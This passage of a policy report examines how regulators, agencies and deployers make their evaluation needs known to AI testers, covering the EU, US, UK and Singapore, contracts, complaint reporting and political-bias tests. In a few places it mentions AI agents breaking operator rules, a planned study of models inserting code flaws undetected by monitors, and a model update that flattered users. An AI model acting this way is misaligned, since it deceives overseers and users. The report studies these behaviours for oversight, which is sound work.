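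Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. If the same failure kept appearing in recruitment tools, the next standard could cover it. Separate audits would then lead to new questions, but most of the institutions this needs don't exist yet. The four people behind the proposal also have an interest in it, since they work for organisations that include an evaluation foundation and an evaluation company. One of them, Reva Schwartz, also helped to write the rail operator's example brief, so the two papers are not independent support for deployer-led testing.

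### Whom consultations reach

On 12 June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and how qualified external evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). External evaluators are the outside organisations that test models for providers under the Code. Applicants had until 21 June to respond, and the workshop was due to take place on 15 July.

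The AI Office selected people with experience of high-quality model evaluations, a record of influential work on governing them, or both. Members of its Network of Evaluators, who had joined through workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, could submit a shorter application if they worked on the topic. These criteria suit a discussion of professional standards, but they gave people who design tests a much better chance of being selected than a hospital or a national regulator that only reads the results.

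The AI Office said that participants' opinions would inform the requirements for external evaluators, but it did not promise in the invitation to publish a response. Three workshops in about 19 months show a continuing relationship with evaluators, but they followed no fixed timetable that researchers could plan around.

The AI Act's scientific panel can prompt enforcement more directly. The Commission appoints up to 60 independent experts to the panel for renewable two-year terms. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model belongs among the most capable ones, whose providers have extra duties. An alert has to set out the facts and the reasons for concern.

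The Commission may then demand information from the provider or evaluate the model itself, but it does not have to do either. An alert can be far more specific than the Code because it concerns one model and one suspected danger, and the panel can send one at any time. The AI Office can investigate quickly only if a suitable test already exists, which is one reason the panel also advises on evaluation tools and benchmarks.

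The panel's members cannot be employees of AI providers. National authorities can call on them for help with enforcement. A deployer that notices a danger has no right to issue an alert and would have to complain to the authorities or persuade the panel to issue one. The AI Office's workshop on external evaluators did not cover the panel, whose members must meet separate requirements.

In the United States, NIST runs a consortium of outside organisations that advise it through task groups. Task Group 8 works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules during training or evaluation. Members of the group gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue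 AI Incident Response Practices*.

The topic came from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's incident response procedures. NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026. The task group could improve the practices, but officials had already chosen the topic. The practices still give evaluators something to measure. They recommend watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before agents resume work, so a researcher could test how often a company's monitoring misses a planted violation.

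Anyone, including people outside the consortium, can answer NIST's public requests for information. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* lists the evaluation company's March 2026 submission on the security of AI agents. But such a request usually has a single deadline, and an agency can use a comment without telling its author.

Government evaluators have a more regular way to influence what gets tested. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security. An agency that worries about a particular kind of attack can therefore raise it with the testers. CAISI can also test in classified settings, so the agency can keep its concern from the public, but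 outside researchers then cannot see which questions agencies have asked.

### AISI's published agendas

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, partly to encourage other researchers and funders to work on the same problems. The agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and influence over people. Dual-use science is work, such as some biology, that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

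The agenda is much more specific than a law. On cyber misuse, AISI wanted simulated business networks and industrial control systems where a model must carry out a sequence of attack steps. It also wanted to compare how well less-skilled people complete cyber tasks with an AI model and with the internet alone. On autonomous systems, it planned to test whether a model could insert security flaws into a developer's code without being caught by the staff who monitor it. An academic could begin designing any of these studies from the description.

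AISI also described the weaknesses of its existing work, which can be as useful to researchers as a list of aims. It had worked with government partners to write questions asking for help with crime, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. These tests used only text, allowed a single exchange and measured only whether the model complied. AISI therefore planned to add images, audio and video, which matter for scams that rely on impersonation.

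Officials influence the agenda through the risk models. AISI works with the Home Office and law enforcement on how criminals might use AI, and with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyberattacks. This means a police force can influence an evaluation even if it would never commission one itself. AISI said the list of risks might change as it gathered views from across governments, society and national security bodies, but set no date or procedure for this.

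Secrecy limits what others can learn from the agenda. AISI left out the details of its dual-use science work and said it could not publish its full methods and objectives. Researchers can see least about the biological and chemical questions, where wrongly guessing what the government already has could waste a lot of specialist time.

The agenda also describes priorities at only one point in time. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts, included no second edition of the agenda by late October 2026, almost 18 months after the first. Many of the posts in between describe new tests, so a researcher can partly infer current priorities from the work AISI has recently finished, although this method reveals old priorities more reliably than new ones.

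On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a shorter statement of priorities for companies that develop advanced models. It followed the Prime Minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for secure development. AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now arise during development itself. It set out the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent.

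AISI said it hoped to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and did not want to impose requirements on them. A voluntary statement can be published quickly, and this one came out less than three weeks after the Prime Minister's speech. But companies can ignore it, and because it is written mainly for developers, independent evaluators learn less from it about what users of results need.

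In a separate announcement on the same day, AI minister Narayan said the government would amend a cyber security bill to include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. These reports could eventually give evaluators better information about what goes wrong in practice, and near misses could show which failures need a test before they cause harm. How useful the reports are will depend on which organisations have to report and what counts as a near miss, and the government has not settled the details.

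### Open questions from the international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks broader questions. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, its members listed eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* published in February 2026. The open questions were:

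1. Should evaluations use risk models?
2. What should evaluators prioritise when money, staff and time are short?
3. What information should they share, and what should they withhold?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test whole AI systems as opposed to models?

The members agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings, but had not agreed that every test needs a risk model. Some attendees noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, as when a tester reports a model's score on a public benchmark. So a regulator should not assume that even a well-run evaluation from a member institute is based on a risk model.

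Three members had each answered one question by July. The French institute, which answered the one on priorities, recommended first identifying the decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. It then suggested quick tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile. The institute itself builds evaluations, and its advice is close to the definition of an information need.

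The Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods, except with sensitive material such as datasets on CBRN threats and new ways around safeguards. Publishing that material could help attackers or let the questions leak into training data. The Singapore institute covered the testing of whole systems, including realistic test environments, representative data, and measures of how a system reached a result as well as whether it succeeded.

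The AI Security Institute described the three essays as building on the February questions, so the network took about five months to publish answers. The discussion was mostly among the same people. Industry and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting in July, but only member institutes wrote the answers. That round did not include an essay on the questions about risk models and report templates. The network plans more best-practice guidance, particularly on AI agents.

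### How the channels compare

The table compares the channels on four points. "Duty to reply" covers any obligation to answer the question or respond to the people who gave input.

| Channel | How specific it is | How regular it is | Money for the work | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code of Practice | Four named risks, with a choice of methods | Applies to each covered model | Providers pay for their own evaluations | Signatories report to the AI Office |
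| Signatories' taskforce | Scenarios for harmful manipulation | Continuing | None for outsiders | None to the public |
| Requests for standards | Subjects such as accuracy; committees write the methods | Rare, with years of work after each | Participants largely cover their own time | Standards bodies report to the Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Yearly from 2028 | Guaranteed demand for audits | Developers must undergo the audit |
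| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No particular test or danger | Lasting designation and register | No guaranteed demand | None |
| AI Office workshop on evaluators | Independence and qualifications | Occasional | None | None promised |
| Scientific panel | One model and one suspected risk | Whenever the panel sees a reason | No budget for building a new test | The Commission may act but need not |
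| NIST task groups | Feedback on guidance | When NIST seeks advice | None | None |
| TRAINS Taskforce | National-security concerns | Regular | CAISI's own budget | Not public |
| AISI research agenda | Detailed studies in several areas | One edition, in May 2025 | AISI's own work and separate grants | None |
| AISI's October 2026 post | Practices for developers | One post | AISI's staff time | None |
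| International network's questions | Broad questions about method | Two rounds in 2026 | None | None, though members answered three of five |

Researchers rarely get both a specific question and money to study it. AISI's agenda describes studies in detail, but researchers who carry them out have no promise that anyone will pay for the work or read it. Illinois law gives auditors steady work but barely defines what they should measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI work with ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, to develop agendas for one or more neglected subjects. The subjects they suggest are ways to verify claims about AI, and tools to identify and trace AI agents. Because ARIA funds research, this could pay for work on those questions without adding to AISI's own grant programmes.

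A standing channel should last and give its users answers, and only a few of the channels do both. The Code does both for the AI Office, which receives a report on each covered model. Its weakness is that the companies being assessed write the reports. TRAINS appears to do both for federal agencies, although outsiders cannot check how often the agencies' requests lead to new tests. Illinois's audits could become a standing channel for state officials from 2028, if the officials receive enough detail to act on.

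The scientific panel is a partial case. It will last and has a path to enforcement, but its experts speak on behalf of users, and the Commission can decide not to follow an alert with an evaluation. The taskforce, the NIST groups and the international network also continue from year to year, but their members are mainly people who build tests or whose systems are tested. AISI publishes its agenda, but readers have no formal way to change the next one.

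### When the government changes

A new government can change what an organisation evaluates without changing the organisation itself. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that, after the change of administration in the United States, CAISI renegotiated its agreements with AI developers to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. One purpose of the new agreements is to give the government a clear picture of international AI competition. Measuring a rival country's progress is a different task from judging whether an American model is safe to release, even if CAISI uses the same cyber tests for both.

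An executive order also directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, so NIST's advisers now belong to an "SI Consortium". Researchers who search for federal priorities using the old names could miss them.

Britain's new government, which took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The agenda AISI published in May concentrated on national security, crime and severe harm. Many deployers still had questions about discrimination, but they could no longer expect AISI to study them. AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*, so its exclusions affect far more research than those of a small institute would.

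Laws change more slowly. The Code's list of large-scale risks is based on the AI Act, so a new Commission could revise the Code or enforce it less strictly, but it could not drop the duty to evaluate without new legislation. State laws are less secure. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override some state AI rules and have CAISI license IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Auditors preparing for Illinois's first audits in 2028 therefore have to consider that Congress might change what they must assess before then.

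## How can deployers and other users make their needs known?

Most government channels deal with models that thousands of organisations may use. A deployer's question is narrower because it concerns one finished product in one setting, used by the deployer's own staff on its own data, and the answer may not hold for another organisation. For example, a regulator might ask whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while a bank that uses the same model to draft emails to wealthy clients needs to know whether the drafts break the rules on investment advice.

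The deployer also has less evidence than the EU's AI Office. It usually gets the public model card and whatever the supplier chooses to add, and rarely sees the developer's test records. It can demand such evidence in a contract, run tests with others, or report problems its staff find when using the system.

### Writing the test into the contract

A contract can also bar a buyer from testing a system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that was about to become one of the first academic customers for a generative AI platform. The licence prohibited the school from conducting any "test or review" of the system. Although the school had experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee, it came close to signing before it got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. The supplier may have included the clause by default, in which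 case other buyers could get it removed by asking. This is a single case from an unnamed school, so it doesn't show how common such clauses are.

A federal agency would have had trouble accepting that licence for a system with serious effects on people. Apart from a separate rule on the ideological neutrality of language models, its main duties come from two memos that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. As Ho and colleagues describe them, an agency that uses "high-impact" AI must:

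- test the system before deployment, in conditions that reflect the real world;
- write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data;
- have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps in that assessment;
- monitor the system after deployment for changes in how it works.

The memo on purchasing extends these duties to contracts, which must support monitoring and regular independent evaluation and must not prevent an agency from sharing the supplier's test results internally. The memo leaves unclear whether "internally" includes sharing with an outside evaluator the agency has hired. Ho and colleagues argue that such evaluators should be included.

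Under the general federal purchasing rules, the agency sets a performance standard in the contract, and the contractor has to keep evidence that the product meets it. The agency can also require a first version for testing before it commits to the full purchase. This puts much of the burden of proof on the supplier, which suits agencies with few technical staff.

Private buyers can copy the approach. Ho and colleagues advise them to refuse "no testing" terms, to insist on the right to experiment and bring in outside evaluators, and to treat the supplier's test sets and error analyses as part of the product. A buyer could also add terms that require notice before the supplier changes the underlying model and that let the buyer share test results with other customers. Without notice, the buyer may be relying on tests of an earlier version of the system.

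The value of a testing requirement depends on the measures the buyer chooses. US Customs and Border Protection runs a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. The agency's parent department reported beating its target on every measure, including the system's uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers refused boarding. None of the measures tracked how often the system flagged the wrong person.

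Stanford researchers worked with Colorado's labour department on a randomised trial of generative AI that helped staff establish the facts in benefits cases. Reviewers liked the tool, and the results improved on past figures, but the trial did not find the expected time savings over a control group. An agency that relied on user satisfaction would have paid for a benefit the trial could not detect. Ho and Martin helped run the trial, so they have a stake in the method, but the example supports their point that a buyer needs a comparison group.

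US law also gives agencies a place to publish such questions. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to write a "learning agenda", a ranked list of questions they need to answer, and a plan of studies to answer them. This is close to a standing channel, but agencies have hardly used it for AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentioned none of them. The two memos set more specific duties, but a new administration can withdraw them without asking Congress.

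### Testing in pairs: Singapore's pilot

Few deployers have staff who can design a test. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began matching deployers with specialist testing firms. By May the pilot had brought together 17 deployers and 16 testers. About half of them were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

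The AI Verify Foundation's (2025) main report sets out the pilot's rules, which kept the work close to real use. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to examine the whole application, not only the language model inside it. The deployer named the risks that mattered most. The deployer and tester then chose which of those risks to test, how to measure them, what data to use and how to score the results.

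Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete output, followed by breaches of ordinary industry rules or internal policies, and offensive or unsafe content. Ready-made benchmarks were little help except for content safety, because no public test contains questions about a company's own documents. Thirteen of the 17 deployers had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Many pairs spent 50–100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. A hospital would need roughly that many to support a 1% limit on unsafe answers, and more if it found any failures.

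Five of the 17 "deployers" had built products for their business clients to use. They have an informed view of what those clients need, but they see it from the supplier's side.

#### A hospital's colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises colonoscopy and laboratory reports and recommends when the patient should be examined again. The hospital eventually wanted to use the summaries at scale without a person checking each one. It had an off-the-shelf score for summary quality, but did not know whether it could trust the score. Such scores may weight every fact equally, but a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

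According to the AI Verify Foundation's (2025) case study of the hospital, the testing firm SoftServe compared eight extracted facts with those that specialists had recorded, and separately compared the recommendation with the specialists' recommendation. Further checks looked for contradictions, such as a summary that found no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) but gave the size of the largest one. The two teams spent about 30 hours on the work and used about 100 anonymised reports.

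The scores are confidential, but two lessons are public. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared considerably more accurate than extracting them all at once. The application also sometimes reached the right recommendation after extracting a wrong fact, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, which could lead to wrong advice for other patients.

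A hundred reports are too few for the hospital's aim. Even if the test found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The case study acknowledges that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports and suggests validating 1,000 to measure real-world accuracy.

Britain has tried a different design for medical products in its AI Airlock programme. Doctors used AI products alongside their normal work with real, anonymised patient data, but the products' output did not affect decisions about patients, according to the UK government. This protects patients and shows whether a product fits into doctors' working day, but not how often doctors would follow bad advice if it could affect patients' care.

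#### A bank's client emails

Standard Chartered tested a tool that drafts emails for the staff who advise its wealthy clients. The bank and the accounting firm PwC started from a broad list of AI risks and rated how much each one mattered for this tool. One risk they prioritized was breaking the rules on investment advice.

The AI Verify Foundation lists two kinds of measure for the tool. One counted how often a draft invented or contradicted information, and the other measured how similar the drafts were across repeated runs of the same inputs. Neither would catch a draft that is accurate and consistent but unsuitable for the client, so compliance needs its own check.

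Resaro tested an assistant for Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software. It checked whether the assistant's written accounts of cases contained the right names, dates and amounts. It then damaged 100 normal queries, for instance by inserting errors or removing values, to see whether the assistant could still handle them. Bank data is often incomplete, so a buyer learns more from this test than from a score on clean data.

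The programme covers many industries, but each of these tests covers a single product. The pilot did not attempt a true sector test, in which several banks would put the same question to their own systems and compare the answers.

#### What followed the pilot

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent sandbox. Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study, but they do not bring regulatory approval, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Regulators can observe unless the participant objects. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, the AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports. That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the newest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a new need, to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines. A user returning with a new need is a good sign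 that a permanent channel works, though the numbers are still small.

Deployers also need a way to tell a good tester from a bad one. In the pilot report, a guest article by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI claims that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A deployer without a statistician would probably not notice the mistake. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms, which several pilot participants had asked for. The programme could help if the assessors check calculations like this one.

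### From single complaints to a testable question

Reports from use can reveal problems that a deployer did not anticipate in its contracts and planned tests. The best-known collections of such reports, incident databases, mostly gather news stories about AI. One entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. The entry shows a need to control how police use such tools, but an evaluator cannot turn it into a test because the problem was the use itself, not a software error. Incident reports make needs clearer to evaluators when they describe what the system did, in what circumstances, and what should have happened.

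In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a more focused reporting scheme, in which people who use or are affected by one AI system report bad experiences with it. An organisation collects the reports over time, looks for patterns and commits to act on any it finds. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity. A developer can fix the system but may ignore the findings, while an outsider has to rely on publicity or the courts to get it fixed.

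An AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, shows how this could work. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system left about such a program. The path from their complaints to a testable question has six steps:

1. **Collect.** Doctors could comment on the notes from each appointment. Between June 2024 and October 2025 they did so for 467 of 50,123 appointments.
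2. **Filter.** The team removed 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety, such as requests for new features. That left 390.
3. **Group.** Software put comments with similar meanings together, and people read and named the groups. The largest, with 72 comments, concerned errors with medication, such as wrong doses or unclear instructions for reducing a dose.
4. **Check who is complaining.** A group of 67 comments on sleep medicine seemed to reflect one specialist who commented often. It shows that the problems exist, but not that the program is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.
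5. **State a hypothesis that could turn out false.** For example, the program makes more medication errors when a patient's dose changes over time than when it stays the same.
6. **Test it on cases that nobody picked.** Reviewers compare recordings with notes for a random sample of appointments, including those that drew no complaint.

The scribe study went as far as the fourth step. The sixth step can be done with a modest sample. For example, if the true error rates were 6% for changing doses and 2% for fixed ones, reviewers would need about 375 appointments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

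The sixth step matters because complaints do not show how often errors occur. Seventy-two comments in 50,123 appointments is about one in 700, but 415 of the 470 doctors never left a comment, and some probably corrected mistakes without reporting them. The hospital could conclude only that medication errors happen and are worth testing for.

Complaints can sometimes support a statistical test. Suppose a charity collects complaints from people whom a bank's algorithm refused a loan, and wants to know whether the algorithm treats Black applicants unfairly. In this invented example, Black applicants make up 20% of all applicants, and the charity assumes that no group is more than 1.5 times as likely to complain as another. Without unfair treatment, Black applicants should then send in at most 27% of the complaints (0.2 × 1.5, divided by 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8). If their share settles at 40%, a greater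 readiness to complain cannot explain it. The method Dai, Raji and colleagues describe relies on an assumption of this kind, and the conclusion fails if the assumption is wrong.

The charity would also recheck the figures as complaints came in. Repeated checks distort an ordinary test, just as adding cases after a failure would distort a hospital's test of a 1% limit. A sequential test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a set level however often the charity checks. A positive result would justify an investigation or help to start a legal case, but it would not prove discrimination by itself.

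Two American systems show why someone has to look for patterns across reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This helps individual customers, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from patterns in the database, although academics have found troubling patterns there. The government's vaccine reporting system is used to find side effects that people report unusually often. Analysis of its reports helped to show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men, which researchers could then study further.

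Complaints on social media can also make users' needs known, although the platforms weren't designed for this. In April 2025, users complained widely that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The examples spread because they were funny or shocking, but reports of a fault that affects only a few patients on complicated medication probably wouldn't spread.

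Public reporting systems like those Dai, Raji and colleagues propose are not yet in common use for AI, so their benefits remain largely untested. People may not bother to report, or may flood the system with false complaints. Long-term funding is also uncertain. Foundations pay for many outside audits, but many of the groups that run them disappear.

### Who gets left out

Small firms have the least influence through any of these routes. A prestigious law school can negotiate with a supplier, but a dental practice usually has to accept the standard terms. Testing is also expensive, and Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained in the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* about its cost and complexity for organisations without big security budgets or expertise in language models. The Singapore pilot's participants included two large banks, a major hospital and an airport, which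 can spare fifty hours of work much more easily than a firm with six employees.

Public services may have the legal right to test AI systems but no staff to do it. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people working full time on evaluation. The Department of Labor's plan for 2023–24 listed 26 evaluation projects, and its plan for 2026 listed two.

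People who are affected by a system but did not buy it have no contract. Job applicants, for example, may not know which program ranked them. Tests cover their interests only if the buyer has a reason to include them. In the pilot, MIND Interview, which makes a tool for screening candidates, tested how its results differed by sex and race, because bias is a legal risk under recruitment law in many places. Far fewer participants chose to test for unfair bias than for accuracy.

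An intermediary could speak for all these groups, but it would need to do different things for each. It could combine small firms' needs into one question. If 25 clinics used the same AI scribe, each could review 15 appointments of each kind, and together they would have the 375 needed to test for medication errors. In practice they would need somewhat more, because appointments at one clinic resemble one another. The intermediary could also write standard contract terms and negotiate them for all 25 clinics.

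For public services, Ho and colleagues suggest a body modelled on MDRC, a non-profit that the Ford Foundation and US federal agencies helped to set up in the 1970s to test social programmes with randomised trials. A fund for AI evaluation could pay for trials that agencies cannot afford. A small US government office did similar work and completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies after 2015, but it no longer exists under the second Trump administration. A body that depends on one government can disappear when policy changes, so a mix of public and charitable money would be safer.

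The intermediary could run the reporting system for people outside the contract. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who had long suspected that the apps underpaid them. The results helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. Patient groups, trade unions and legal charities already hear complaints about AI systems, and they could record them in a form evaluators can use. They would have to watch for gaps in these records, since some groups report problems less often than others.

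### Assurance for one buyer, research for everyone

Deployers may not want their tests to become research. A bank pays for a test to learn whether its own tool is safe to use, and gains nothing if its competitors learn the same thing for free. A published failure may also alarm its customers or give a lawyer evidence against it. Testing firms also want to protect their methods. The pilot supports this, because the organisers did not ask to see any results, and participants might well have stayed away if asked to share them.

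Others can learn from a test without seeing its results. The terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keep results private but require participants to publish the risks they considered, the design of the test, how they decided what counted as a good result, the difficulties, and the effort involved. For example, another hospital could use SoftServe's lesson about extracting facts one at a time without knowing how well Changi's application performed.

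Researchers can also learn from published designs what deployers want to measure. When 13 of 17 organisations struggle to find test data, a need no single deployer would have revealed, a university or public funder has good reason to work on methods for producing it.

Organisations have more reason to share test results when many of them buy the same product. A medication error that an AI scribe makes in one hospital may well occur in another, and a supplier can dismiss one customer's complaint more easily than ten matching ones. Public buyers have an extra reason to publish their results, since taxpayers paid for the tests. They could withhold sensitive details and still report the error rate.

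The conflict remains despite these replies. A buyer who reads only about methods cannot tell which products failed, and participants who join partly to showcase their work have little reason to say much about embarrassing results. Contracts that let customers share findings confidentially might produce more honest information than publication.

An application qualifies for Singapore's sandbox only if testing it would teach the organisers something new. The rule makes sense for research, but it favours the first hospital to test a kind of chatbot over the fifth, whose patients need the assurance just as much. The organisers were working towards paying part of the testers' fees if the testing took place in Singapore. If the same rule applies to that funding, the fifth hospital will have to pay the full fee or go without a test.

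## Do these channels change which evaluations get built?

Developers have published tests on several subjects soon after governments asked about them, but the timing doesn't show that the requests led to the tests. Developers also listen to customers, journalists and their own researchers, and officials often ask about dangers that researchers have already begun to study.

### Signs that a request made a difference

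A request has changed the evaluation agenda if, without it, a test would not exist, would have appeared later or would measure something else. Nobody can rerun history without the request, so the evidence has to be indirect. It is strongest when a test:

- followed the request in time;
- measures what the request asked about, in similar words;
- got its money from whoever made the request;
- has no other obvious reason to exist.

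Timing alone is weak evidence of whether a request led to a test. A company may start work before a rule is final because it has read a draft or heard a speech, so even a test that came first may have been influenced by the request. Similar wording can also be weak evidence, since officials and researchers borrow terms from each other. A test that reproduces something peculiar to the request, such as an unusual definition, is stronger evidence. Payment ties a test closely to a request, though funders sometimes pay for work that the researchers would have done anyway.

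An outsider can judge whether a test would exist without the request by looking for earlier versions of it, statements the company made before the request, and companies that the request did not cover. If those companies built the same test at the same time, something other than the request probably explains it. Existing tests can also influence regulation, when officials put them into a rule.

The EU's €9 million tender comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because the AI Office helps set the scenarios and pays for the tests. But its contractors have not announced a finished test. Developers have published tests around two other requests, neither of which came with funding.

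### Political bias and the US purchasing rule

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not deliberately build hidden partisan judgements into its answers.

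The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance. The guidance had to let vendors show that they were open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation (Federal Register, 2025). OMB published the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks after the deadline.

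OMB's guidance relies less on bias tests than the order might suggest. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations. OMB gives the example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". If the agency doesn't ask, a vendor can sell it a model that the vendor has never tested for political bias.

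By then two of the largest developers had already published such tests. The dates matter here:

| Date | Government | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | An earlier executive order calls for AI free from ideological bias | |
| February 2025 | | Anthropic starts reporting political-bias results for each new model |
| 15 July 2025 | | OpenAI announces that it is developing new tests of political bias |
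| 23 July 2025 | The order on "woke AI" | |
| 9 October 2025 | | OpenAI publishes its test |
| 13 November 2025 | | Anthropic publishes an automated version of its test |
| 11 December 2025 | OMB's guidance | |
| 11 March 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies | |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

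Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approach the same disputed subject, such as health policy, from opposite political sides. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the tested model refused.

The order is a poor explanation for either test. Eight days before it, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) reported that the company had held months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, and was already developing the new evaluations. Anthropic had used paired prompts for five months before the order. Neither company mentions the order in its account of its finished test, but this is weak evidence, since a company may not want to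 appear to take political instructions.

It is harder to rule out that the companies anticipated the order. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319* notes that the administration had complained of ideological bias in AI since January 2025. Anthropic's first results came within weeks of that, which left little time to start the work from scratch, and the company says it has trained its models to discuss politics even-handedly since early 2024. OpenAI's work could more easily have begun as a response to the new administration.

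The tests also match only half of the order, because both concern neutrality and neither checks whether a model gets history or science right. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that a coalition of civil society groups told OMB that xAI's Grok broke the order. The coalition's evidence included Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and apparent doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, slightly above Anthropic's own models at 94% and 95%. Both findings could be right, because the test compares how a model treats opposing requests, and a model can treat them equally while getting facts wrong. An agency that took the score as proof of compliance would have checked only one of the order's two principles.

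The rule also did not pay for the tests. The government's contracts with these companies were worth almost nothing. Hickok reports that xAI charged 42 cents per agency for 18 months of Grok, and that OpenAI's deal cost $1. Access to millions of government users may be worth far more to a developer than these prices, so the rule could still be a strong incentive. But it rewards documents more than new tests, and OMB's guidance does not require anyone independent to check the documents. For existing contracts, the guidance asks agencies to add the new terms only where practicable, or at the latest when they extend the contract.

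There are several other reasons why a company would build a test like this in 2025:

- Users wanted it. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models. More neutral answers won more users' trust.
- The political pressure went well beyond purchasing. Fortune (2025) set Anthropic's announcement against the administration's wider campaign against "woke AI".
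- Companies were competing. Anthropic compared its models with four rivals, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) put the result beside OpenAI's claim, a month earlier, that GPT-5 was its least biased model yet.

The purchasing rule may even have drawn on existing tests. OMB's example of paired prompts appeared four weeks after Anthropic published its automated version and ten months after Anthropic began reporting results from the method. OMB does not say where it got the example, and asking the same question from both sides is simple enough that officials could have thought of it themselves.

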